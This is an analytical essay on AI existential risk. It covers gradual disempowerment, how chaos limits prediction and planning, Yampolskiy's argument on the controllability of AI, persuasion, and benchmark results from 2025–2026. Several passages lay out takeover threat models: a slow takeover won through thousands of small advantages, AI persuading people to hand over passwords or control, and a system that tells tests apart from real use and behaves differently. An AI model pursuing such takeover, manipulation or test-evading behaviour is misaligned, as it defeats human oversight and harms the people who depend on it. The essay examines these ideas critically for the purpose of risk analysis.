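A machine can also do harm by doing exactly what someone else wants. In *Semi-Autonomous Godlike Artificial Intelligence (SAGAI) Is Conceivable*, Robert West thinks that the outcome could depend mainly on who controls the AI. If powerful AI serves a small group that wants ever more wealth and power, it could create a world that few people would want, or be able, to live in. If democratic institutions control it for everyone's good, it could help people judge evidence better and deal with threats such as climate change and pandemics. West sees a few very rich companies dominating the technology and a growing open-source movement as a possible counterweight, but he doesn't predict which side will win.

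Barry Smith would accept that machines without judgment can do harm, since he compares machines to guns in the hands of people with evil ends. But the comparison leaves out that a ruler who wants to shoot at a crowd needs many people willing to do it. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on protesters mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. Landgrebe and Smith try to calm people's fears by pointing out that machines have no will, but a tyrant would count this as an advantage, because machines without a will cannot mutiny.

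In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, J. Mark Bishop worries about weapons for the opposite reason, that nobody may be in control of them. Like Landgrebe and Smith, he denies that computers can match the human mind, but he still thinks Stephen Hawking was right to see an existential danger in autonomous machines.

The laws of war require a soldier to tell combatants from civilians, to keep force in proportion and to judge whether force is necessary. Bishop doubts that present or foreseeable AI can do this reliably. He cites a Human Rights Watch example in which a frightened mother runs after her children and shouts at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could recognize her fear and hold fire, while an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

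Bishop also fears what happens when such systems react to each other. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a scholarly book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other seller's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Either rule would have done little harm on its own, but together they multiplied both prices by about 1.27 each round, and the more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93.

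Bishop imagines robot armies on both sides of the border between the two Koreas, and a minor incursion that turns into a nuclear war before anyone can stop it. When he wrote, South Korea had tested armed sentry robots there, but soldiers operated them from a command centre. His scenario requires governments to let the robots operate without those soldiers, which they may do if waiting for a human decision means losing.

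### Whether such harm could be existential

A grounded ship and an overpriced book are far less severe than an existential catastrophe. The nuclear war Bishop describes would come much closer, but researchers disagree about whether even a full nuclear war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and it would not put machines in control of anything.

Putting machines in charge can make the worst outcomes more likely even if it makes ordinary mistakes rarer. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misjudging a new disease. About 50 will get it wrong, and the other 950 can correct them. If 1,000 copies of a program with only a 0.5 per cent chance of misjudging it replace the doctors, the average number of mistakes falls from 50 to 5, but for one new disease in 200, all 1,000 copies will be wrong. If doctors have stopped practising by then, there may be nobody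 left to notice the mistake.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms might add up. Her decisive hypothesis is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, such as a superintelligent machine turning on humanity. Her accumulative hypothesis is that less severe disruptions gradually weaken society until a further event, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions are the kind people usually treat as ethical problems, such as manipulation, misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses. She says her argument does not depend on whether the AI is generally intelligent.

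The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe differently, as a single decisive event, so a combination of events that is bad in sum does not qualify. But this is a choice of definition, and a slow collapse would be no better for the people living through it. The two hypotheses are also more similar than they seem, because Kasirzadeh's collapse includes a decisive moment too. She disagrees with Ord about how much of the damage comes before it.

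A more serious difficulty is that Kasirzadeh does not say how much damage is too much. She mentions critical thresholds but leaves others to set them, so it is hard to tell whether a society is approaching one. She would also have to show that the collapse would be permanent. The Black Death killed at least a quarter of Europe's people, but European civilization recovered.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a better answer to whether the harm would be permanent, because in its account people lose the means of recovering. Voting and shopping are part of why economies and governments serve people as well as they do, but in the paper's view a larger part is that economies and governments need people in order to function.

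Companies need workers, so workers have wages to spend, and what they buy determines much of what companies make. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Even a dictator needs human agents, who may refuse an order or stage a coup.

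No known state has been entirely independent of its people. The closest example is a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. Its government needs little tax from ordinary citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so it has less reason to listen to everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a similar effect on a much larger scale. If machines do most of the work, most tax will come from the profits they generate, and if machines also do the policing, a government will have little to fear from protest.

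Competition could bring this about without anyone planning it. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals for the same reason. At first, people might grow richer while having less and less say. Later, machines might outbid them for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen even if no machine sought power and every machine did exactly what its user asked. Giving each system a well-meaning owner would therefore not be enough, which makes the problem harder than West suggests.

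Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy institution will restrain a failing one. If the state taxed the owners of machines and paid everybody an income, they argue, the problem would move from the economy to politics, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also point out that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape government policy and public attitudes.

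Landgrebe and Smith could raise a stronger objection to Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that machines will outcompete people in almost every role. If machines can never judge, people will remain necessary wherever judgment is needed, just as even oil states still need human soldiers.

A company can save money by replacing people with machines that do the work less well, so this objection fails. Suppose a clerk costs a company $40,000 a year and makes mistakes that cost it another $2,000, while a program costs $5,000 and makes mistakes that cost $20,000. The company saves $17,000 a year by using the program, even though the program's mistakes are ten times as expensive. If customers have to pay for the mistakes, the company saves $35,000.

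Machines could also do harm without making everybody dispensable. Oil has no intelligence, yet it can make a government less answerable to its citizens. A government that needed only a tenth of its people would have reason to look after that tenth, but less reason to look after the rest. Some humans would then rule over others, which is not an AI takeover, though it could be an existential catastrophe if it lasted forever. So if Landgrebe and Smith are right about judgment, they can rule out institutions that need no people, but not institutions that need few enough to be terrible for most people.

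Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society adapts to it. He thinks they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and that they count only the feedback that makes matters worse. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People respond to what they think is happening, and they may organize against a danger long before it fully develops.

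This criticism is fair about how smoothly the decline proceeds in both accounts, but less so about the reasons Kulveit and colleagues give for expecting resistance to fail. They argue that people and institutions who hold out will lose ground to those who don't, and that limits on AI in one country may leave it weaker than its rivals. They do not claim the outcome is inevitable. They suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps.

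Jedlička expects that opposition may bring major social conflict, and that the greatest disruptions may come from people's expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology. If he is right, governments and companies could do serious harm by acting on the belief that AGI was coming, even if it never arrived. An impossibility proof would prevent that harm only if the people in charge believed it.

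### What the subtitle promises

In their reply to Fjelland, Landgrebe and Smith leave the value of technology to sociologists, but add that every technology changes culture. Some things disappear, such as folklore and religious practices, while others emerge, and they prefer to leave complaints about this to cultural critics. They think most people in any culture follow fixed habits and take their views from those around them. In their view, technology moves these people from one habit to another, "from the rosary to the iPhone", without making them any more stupid. They write that because most people care so little for intellectual matters, it does not matter too much how those people spend their time.

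A few lines earlier, they had said of the loss of map reading that technology can make its users stupid. The two statements are compatible if they mean that people lose particular skills, not general intelligence. But Fjelland's argument depends only on the loss of particular skills, and nobody has suggested that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* were stupid. The remark about how people spend their time concerns their leisure, while the more serious harms come from decisions that others use machines to make about them.

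On the last page of their book, Landgrebe and Smith say the main challenge from AI will be to find new occupations for people whose jobs machines take over. They are confident that such occupations will appear, as they have in the past, in ways that nobody could have predicted. This confidence is odd, because they are extrapolating from the history of employment after accusing believers in AGI of extrapolating from a century of innovation. They also hold that nobody can model complex systems reliably, and an economy is surely a complex system.

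A better argument would be that if machines can never do everything people can, some work will always be left for people. But that work may be scarce or badly paid, and may give the people who do it little influence over anyone.

Landgrebe and Smith concede still more when they propose replacing "AI ethics" with the "ethics of human uses of AI", which would make little sense if no human use were dangerous. So "Artificial Intelligence without Fear" can at most relieve the fear that machines will turn on people of their own accord. But the popular fear that Smith set out to calm was also about harmful change. His book has an argument about the takeover, but he and Landgrebe leave most of the discussion of harmful change to sociologists.

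## What an unpredictable world does to planners and to safety guarantees

Landgrebe and Smith's confidence that new jobs will appear is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can reliably model a complex system such as an economy. If that view is right, a machine that tries to steer markets, governments and crowds can't predict what they will do, which should reassure anyone who fears a takeover. But engineers who want to know in advance that a machine will do no harm in such systems face the same difficulty.

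### How fast a forecast goes bad

The easiest kind of unpredictability to calculate is chaos, which is one of the seven properties that Landgrebe and Smith list. In a chaotic system, a small error about the starting point grows by roughly the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If the error is e at the start and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

e × 2^(t/d)

If the forecast's error starts at e and doubles every d days, the forecast stays useful for d × log₂(E/e) days, where E is the largest error anyone can tolerate.

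Suppose a forecast's error doubles every day and the forecast is useful for ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would add only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement would add about ten more, so data a million times better would extend the forecast from ten days to about thirty.

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the long-term effects of AI, imagines a frictionless pinball table on which a ball bounces between three round bumpers (Heninger 2023). Each bumper has a radius of 2 cm, and they stand at least 5 cm apart. Because the bumpers are curved, two balls on slightly different paths leave at different angles, and the gap between them grows at least fivefold with each bounce. If the gap starts at the width of an atom, after twelve bounces it is 2.4 cm. That is more than a bumper's radius,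 so a ball that should have hit the middle of a bumper may miss it completely.

Nobody can place the ball much more precisely than that, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more exactly one fixes its position. So no player can plan more than about twelve bounces ahead, no matter how intelligent it is or how large its computer is.

### What a planner loses

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outdo humans at nearly everything. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that there is no room for improvement, while others leave little room because they are too hard for anyone to do well. For example, weather simulations that look more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than a guess from historical averages.

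The argument from unpredictability works best against one kind of story about AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) retells a version in which a machine locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with tiny factories able to kill everyone. No amount of intelligence could plan such a chain, because it would pass through one chaotic system after another. However, according to the page, few people's concerns about AI depend on this story.

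Heninger and Johnson think that chaos may also protect people from manipulation. Individual nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and prediction errors typically grow large in less than a second. If this affects behaviour, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original, so a machine could not rehearse a conversation on the copy until it found the words that worked.

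But Heninger and Johnson also say that one can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when its path is unpredictable. A persuader who can't tell who will give in may still know that about one person in a thousand does, and write to a million people. Fraudsters already work this way. The unpredictability of individuals is a much better protection when a plan depends on one particular person, such as the only official who can authorize something.

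People also cope with chaos by avoiding it. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back, over and over. On the forum LessWrong, where Heninger and Johnson also posted *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one reader used the same example to argue that intelligence is less about predicting things than about acting to make the outcomes one wants likely. Another said that a sensible machine would make plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. AI Impacts concedes that engineers can sometimes remove the chaos from a system, or control the system by correcting it often, and that chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables.

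Control by constant correction stops working when contact is lost, which another LessWrong reader found mildly reassuring. If a machine could influence someone only by continually adjusting what it said, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to undo the effect. That would help a person who suspected the influence, but not one who consulted the machine every day and was happy with it.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the shortest reply to Heninger and Johnson. It says that arguments of this kind would also imply that humans cannot plan, yet humans live among the same chaotic systems and plan anyway. To conclude that a machine could not plan much better, one would also have to assume that humans have already found nearly all the regularities there are, which would rule out most future human progress as well.

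In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman offered some evidence for a claim like this. They argued that intelligence helps most with short-term goals, while long-term ones depend on rules of thumb that more intelligence hardly improves. They concluded that people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives.

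AI Impacts doubts the conclusion. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and companies that look for both will end up with people who score a little lower on each. This would explain the Swedish data even if intelligence were very useful in the job. AI Impacts accepts that the gap between humans and a superintelligence may be smaller than many people expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero.

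### Forecasting contests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar claim in a testable form in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI is a tool that people can stay in control of, like electricity or the internet. In their view, many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from the randomness of the events themselves, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

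The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will score 0.21 on average, and one who says 60 per cent will score 0.22. The uncertainty of the event accounts for 0.21 of both scores, and the difference in skill adds only 0.01 to the second.

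Over fifty questions of this kind, the worse forecaster would finish ahead about one time in five, so contest rankings may partly reflect luck. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cup each season with about that many questions, and in the summer of 2025 an AI system finished in the top ten. The Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), a blog post about a *Time* magazine story, has a title that overstates this result. One system in the top ten is impressive, but it doesn't show that AI systems beat the best humans.

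Larger comparisons show AI systems catching up with the best human forecasters. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites results from ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In these results, language models have overtaken the median member of the public but still trail "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, by about 20 per cent. The institute's trend line shows them drawing level by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts this sooner, within about six months, because developers improve results by building extra software around the models. It also reports that a few of the top human forecasters are no longer confident of beating the machines.

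Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench measures new models against a frozen human baseline. Some of the questions also concern data series such as temperatures and stock prices, which are very different from geopolitics. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test includes only yes-or-no questions and doesn't cover teamwork or how forecasters update their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but its objections are relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about teams.

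Even if machines come to match human forecasters, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. If humans are near the limit of what anyone can predict, improving machines should approach human scores and then stop. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction fails only if machines do much better than the best human teams. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that the room for improvement depends on the question. A better method might improve only a little on the best existing ones at predicting whether the United States will bomb Iran this year. But somebody who really understood AI might do far better than anyone does now at predicting whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

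An error is also irreducible only relative to what the forecaster knows. The chance of an invasion may be 30 per cent for somebody who reads the newspapers and 95 per cent for somebody who reads the general's messages. Forecasting contests are a fair test of skill because everybody has much the same public information, but a machine trying to gain power would not be limited to that information. If it could break into computers, or if officials used it to draft their letters, it might predict governments better than any superforecaster, even if it were no more skilled at forecasting.

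### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction is harder to check because of the phrase about self-interest. They think many persuasion experiments set too easy a task. In some, people only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they were asked to make only a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure.

AI has since done well on a test of the kind they criticize. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When the researchers gave GPT-4 some personal details about its opponent, it was more persuasive in about 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner.

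This result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-4's human rivals were ordinary participants rather than trained persuaders, and changing one's mind in an online debate has no real consequences. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also cites the cases of people who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and of a man whose chatbot may have encouraged his attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are terrible, but they do not settle the question, because they involve a few people out of an enormous number of users and nobody can say what those people would have done otherwise.

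Even if the prediction holds, it may offer little protection. People can help a machine gain power while doing what they believe is in their own interests. A minister who lets software run the tax office may expect to save money and win votes, and an employee who gives an AI agent her password may just want to finish work sooner. An AI that could persuade people to do only what seemed good for them at the time could still get them to do most of what a takeover would require.

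A better argument for Narayanan and Kapoor's position is that people react to those who try to influence them. A reader of AI Snake Oil, the newsletter where they also published the essay, pointed out that someone who is thwarted will work out what is in the way and change course, so a persuader faces people who keep adapting. The reader tried to derive this from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but the argument doesn't need it. Spam filters and fraud warnings exist because people learned to recognize particular tricks. We can learn little from experiments lasting a few minutes about how well AI persuasion would work on people who had spent years getting used to it.

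### The same uncertainty for both sides

A machine trying to outmanoeuvre humanity would have to beat opponents who can't predict the world either. Unpredictability reduces the more skilled side's advantage but doesn't remove it, and how much remains depends on how many times the two sides compete.

Suppose luck decides nearly everything, so a machine has a 52 per cent chance of winning each contest with people. If it stakes everything on one contest, it will lose almost half the time. But if the outcome depends on who wins most of 1,001 separate contests, the machine will win about nine times in ten. Casinos make money in the same way from games that nobody can predict.

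Chaos is therefore a better reason to doubt a sudden seizure of power than a gradual one. A coup is a single gamble, while a slow takeover could consist of thousands of contracts, appointments and trades, and a slight advantage in each would be enough to win overall. The calculation assumes that the contests are independent and that people never notice they are losing. They might notice, and then change the rules or stop taking part.

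Other advantages do not depend on long forecasts. AI Impacts says a machine could beat humans at pinball by reacting faster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that speed is a real human limitation, and use it to explain why people can add almost nothing to a chess computer. When a situation changes from minute to minute, someone who can reassess and correct course every second needs much less foresight than someone who has to call a meeting. An unpredictable world therefore makes long-range planning less valuable and quick reactions more valuable, and machines are better placed to react quickly.

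### An argument against alignment

Anyone who wants a guarantee that an AI system is safe is also trying to predict something. The anonymous reviewer for Astral Codex Ten offered, half in jest, a "Straussian" reading of Landgrebe and Smith's book. The philosopher Leo Strauss thought that some authors hid their real message beneath the surface of the text. On this reading, what the book shows to be impossible is the alignment of AI rather than AI itself. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

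1. A machine with human-level intelligence would be a complex system.
2. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to guarantee what it will do.
3. People can nevertheless build complex systems, since they often build things they don't understand.
4. So people may build such a machine, but they can never prove that it is safe.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the first two steps and reject the third. In their reply to the symposium, they insist that a machine always remains a machine and that no engineered system can run the processes of a complex system, but can at best approximate some of them. The reviewer shares their pessimism about prediction but not about engineering, and the earlier objections about breeding, training and testing are reasons to think that one can accept the first without the second.

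The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion without any theory of the brain. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally stops in the middle of the motorway, while a more sensible one waits until it reaches the hard shoulder. A third guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives on to the next services. A fourth doesn't wait for orders and stops at a gym because it thinks the passenger needs exercise. As the cars understand more, they become safer in one respect, but the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy doubts that any point on this scale offers both safety and control.

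The example describes a real trade-off, but people accept such trade-offs all the time. A passenger who tells a taxi driver to stop wants the driver to pull over safely, and does not meaningfully lose control of the taxi when the driver does so. Yampolskiy also offers a paradox: if someone orders a perfectly obedient machine to disobey, it can neither obey nor disobey the order. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but a machine that fails only on this one is not dangerous.

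His argument from unpredictability is stronger. Nobody can predict exactly which steps a more intelligent system will take, because anybody who could would be just as intelligent. The result can still be predictable. A weak chess player can safely predict that a strong program will win, even without being able to guess its next move. But safety often depends on the steps too, since a machine can do a lot of damage while reaching the goal it was given.

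Engineers can write programs that they are able to check, even though no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a certain thing. This limit therefore supports Yampolskiy less than it might seem to. In 2009, an Australian team finished a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says.

A safety proof needs a specification, which somebody has to write. Programmers can state precisely what it means for a program to keep out of another program's memory, but nobody can state as precisely what it means for a program not to harm people, because that depends on what people do with its output and how others respond. A proof that a program won't harm people would have to include a model of the world around it, and Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody will ever have such a model. Their premises therefore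 rule out a proof that a machine is safe in use, even if the machine is perfectly predictable in isolation.

### When a machine stops being predictable

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the machine's predictability is valuable. If engineers can build only logic systems, they can always know what their machines will do, and the reviewer's unpredictable AI will never exist.

This is partly right. If the settings of a language model are fixed, including the random numbers it uses, it will give the same answer to the same question every time on suitable hardware. Engineers can also copy it, rewind it and put it through a situation again, which nobody can do with a human employee.

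Testers can test a machine only on the questions they think of. Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could collect the data needed to train a machine for conversation, because a conversation can go in too many ways. For the same reason, nobody could test a machine on every possible conversation.

Testing on a sample gives weaker assurance. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, one can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than three times in 10,000. If people use it a million times a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day. The figure holds only as long as real use resembles the tests. Real use will drift away from the tests as the world changes, and a system that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each.

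Landgrebe and Smith's own example also undermines the reply. They say that a nuclear reactor is a logic system, "but when it gets out of control, it becomes a complex system." They presumably mean that the models stop applying once the core has melted, which is true. But then a machine is a logic system only while conditions stay within the range its designers had in mind. The claim that machines are predictable therefore only means that they are predictable while under control, which people who fear a loss of control already accept.

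The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 shows how a reactor can leave that range. During a test, the operators brought the reactor to low power, pulled out most of its control rods, and then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core as they went in, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor exploded. Engineers had noticed this effect three years earlier at a reactor in Lithuania, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know about it. The physics was well understood, but the designers had not allowed for the way people, procedures and machine combined.

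The history of nuclear power also counts against the stronger versions of the reviewer's and Yampolskiy's claims. Nobody has proved mathematically that a nuclear power station is safe. Engineers rely on wide margins, several independent ways to shut down and thick containment buildings, and most reactors have run for decades without a serious accident. Safety can therefore be possible without a formal guarantee, and anybody who concludes from the lack of a proof that alignment is hopeless is asking for perfection, as Rapaport accused Landgrebe and Smith of doing.

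After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers changed the control rods and fuel in their other reactors of the same type, some of which are still running. They could do this because the accident left people able to learn from it. Yampolskiy's best argument is that this may not be true of a machine powerful enough to take over. By definition, humans cannot reverse a takeover, so engineers could not use the first one to improve the design.

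## What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 were too weak to take permanent control of anything, so people could study their failures. Their record also helps test the necessity premise. A proof that machines cannot have anything like human understanding would be very reassuring if dangerous skills only ever appeared together with such understanding, but much less so if they appeared without it.

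There is no agreed test for understanding, but researchers have measured forecasting, persuasion and several other abilities that understanding is supposed to bring. They have also recorded cases of AI systems doing things nobody had asked for.

### Games without instructions

Landgrebe and Smith, following Scheler, treat a fitting response to a new situation as the mark of intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test that comes fairly close to checking for this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that people find easy and machines find hard, released the test in March 2026.

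The test consists of small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The designers used no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They kept 110 of the 135 games private and tried to make each one unlike existing video games and unlike the others. A machine therefore cannot do well just by remembering games from its training, though practice on similar puzzles may help.

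The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If h is a typical successful person's number of moves on a level and a is the machine's, the machine scores

(h/a)²

for that level, or nothing if it doesn't finish. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6 per cent. The foundation also limits the credit for beating the human figure and gives later levels more weight.

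The foundation says humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. Most people would score well below 100 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. On the foundation's standard harness, the best score in March was 0.5 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on a different one.

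In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game record when it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both kinds of harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two figures come from different harnesses.

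The standard harness is the right one for comparing models. The other harness, which lets a model keep its own reasoning from move to move, may be fairer for comparing a machine with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses, since one that researchers had built around a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. But letting a model keep its own reasoning doesn't give it anybody else's knowledge of the games.

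On the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected even successful machines to need far more exploration than people.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that players explore these games by trial and error, so neither Astra nor the human testers showed intelligence in Scheler's sense. They could add that every game has fixed rules, and that they have always accepted machines can beat people in such confined settings. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

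Both replies are fair, but people who make them concede a lot. AlphaGo had practised Go, while Astra had to learn the rules of each game as it played. OpenAI may have trained it on similar puzzles, and the foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code though nobody had mentioned it. Astra's run on the standard harness also cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. The results show that a machine can quickly master an unfamiliar system when the system is small and its rules stay the same, though they don't show that Astra understood the games as a person would.

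### How long a task an AI system can finish

A takeover would take many steps, so it matters how long a task AI systems can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. It then gives the same task to AI agents, which are systems that use tools and work through many steps by themselves. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed four times in five.

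METR's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete half the time. It was under four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR published a larger study in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites the news site The Information and writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

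The 80 per cent horizons are far shorter than the 50 per cent horizons. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had measured a month earlier, had a shorter 50 per cent horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a longer 80 per cent horizon (32 minutes). So a newer model can be better at long tasks without being more reliable at short ones.

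METR assumes that the chance of success on a task of length t follows the curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give a b of about 0.58, which means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third. On this curve the model would fail about one in thirteen tasks that take a person four minutes, but complete about two in five of those that take a person eight hours. Few human programmers have a record like that, since someone who can do a hard day's work will hardly ever fail at a four-minute job.

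This gap matters for a plan with many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. If the machine can notice a failed step and retry it once, the figure rises to about 66 per cent. But second attempts don't always help. According to METR, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A failed attempt could also hurt the machine's chances in a struggle with people, who might notice it.

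METR has doubts about its own measurements. Its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and a program can check the answers. The people it times are new to the task, so they take longer than someone who does such work daily. Agents do much worse when a person judges all of their work than when automatic checks do. METR also calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on the task set it used until November, and in March 2026 it corrected a mistake that affected its figures. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon is well below that limit, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

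The doubling times may also be misleading. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive than it looks on a chart, but it doesn't affect the later growth in the same way, because beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks are harder for AI.

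### Work that calls for judgment

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers are a useful check because they concern real work. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

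OpenAI's best model can reportedly do a week's work half the time on METR's tasks, but the company's agents complete fewer than half of its own three-hour tasks. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, emphasizes this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that real work is far messier than tests, and that at 80 per cent reliability OpenAI's agents improved much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied.

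Naam is right that the test results exaggerate what agents can do in an office, but OpenAI warns that its own figures may understate agents' abilities, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as they improve. Although growth was slower than forecast, success on the longer tasks still nearly tripled within the year.

Agents did worst on tasks that require judging what is worth doing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR's November study. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

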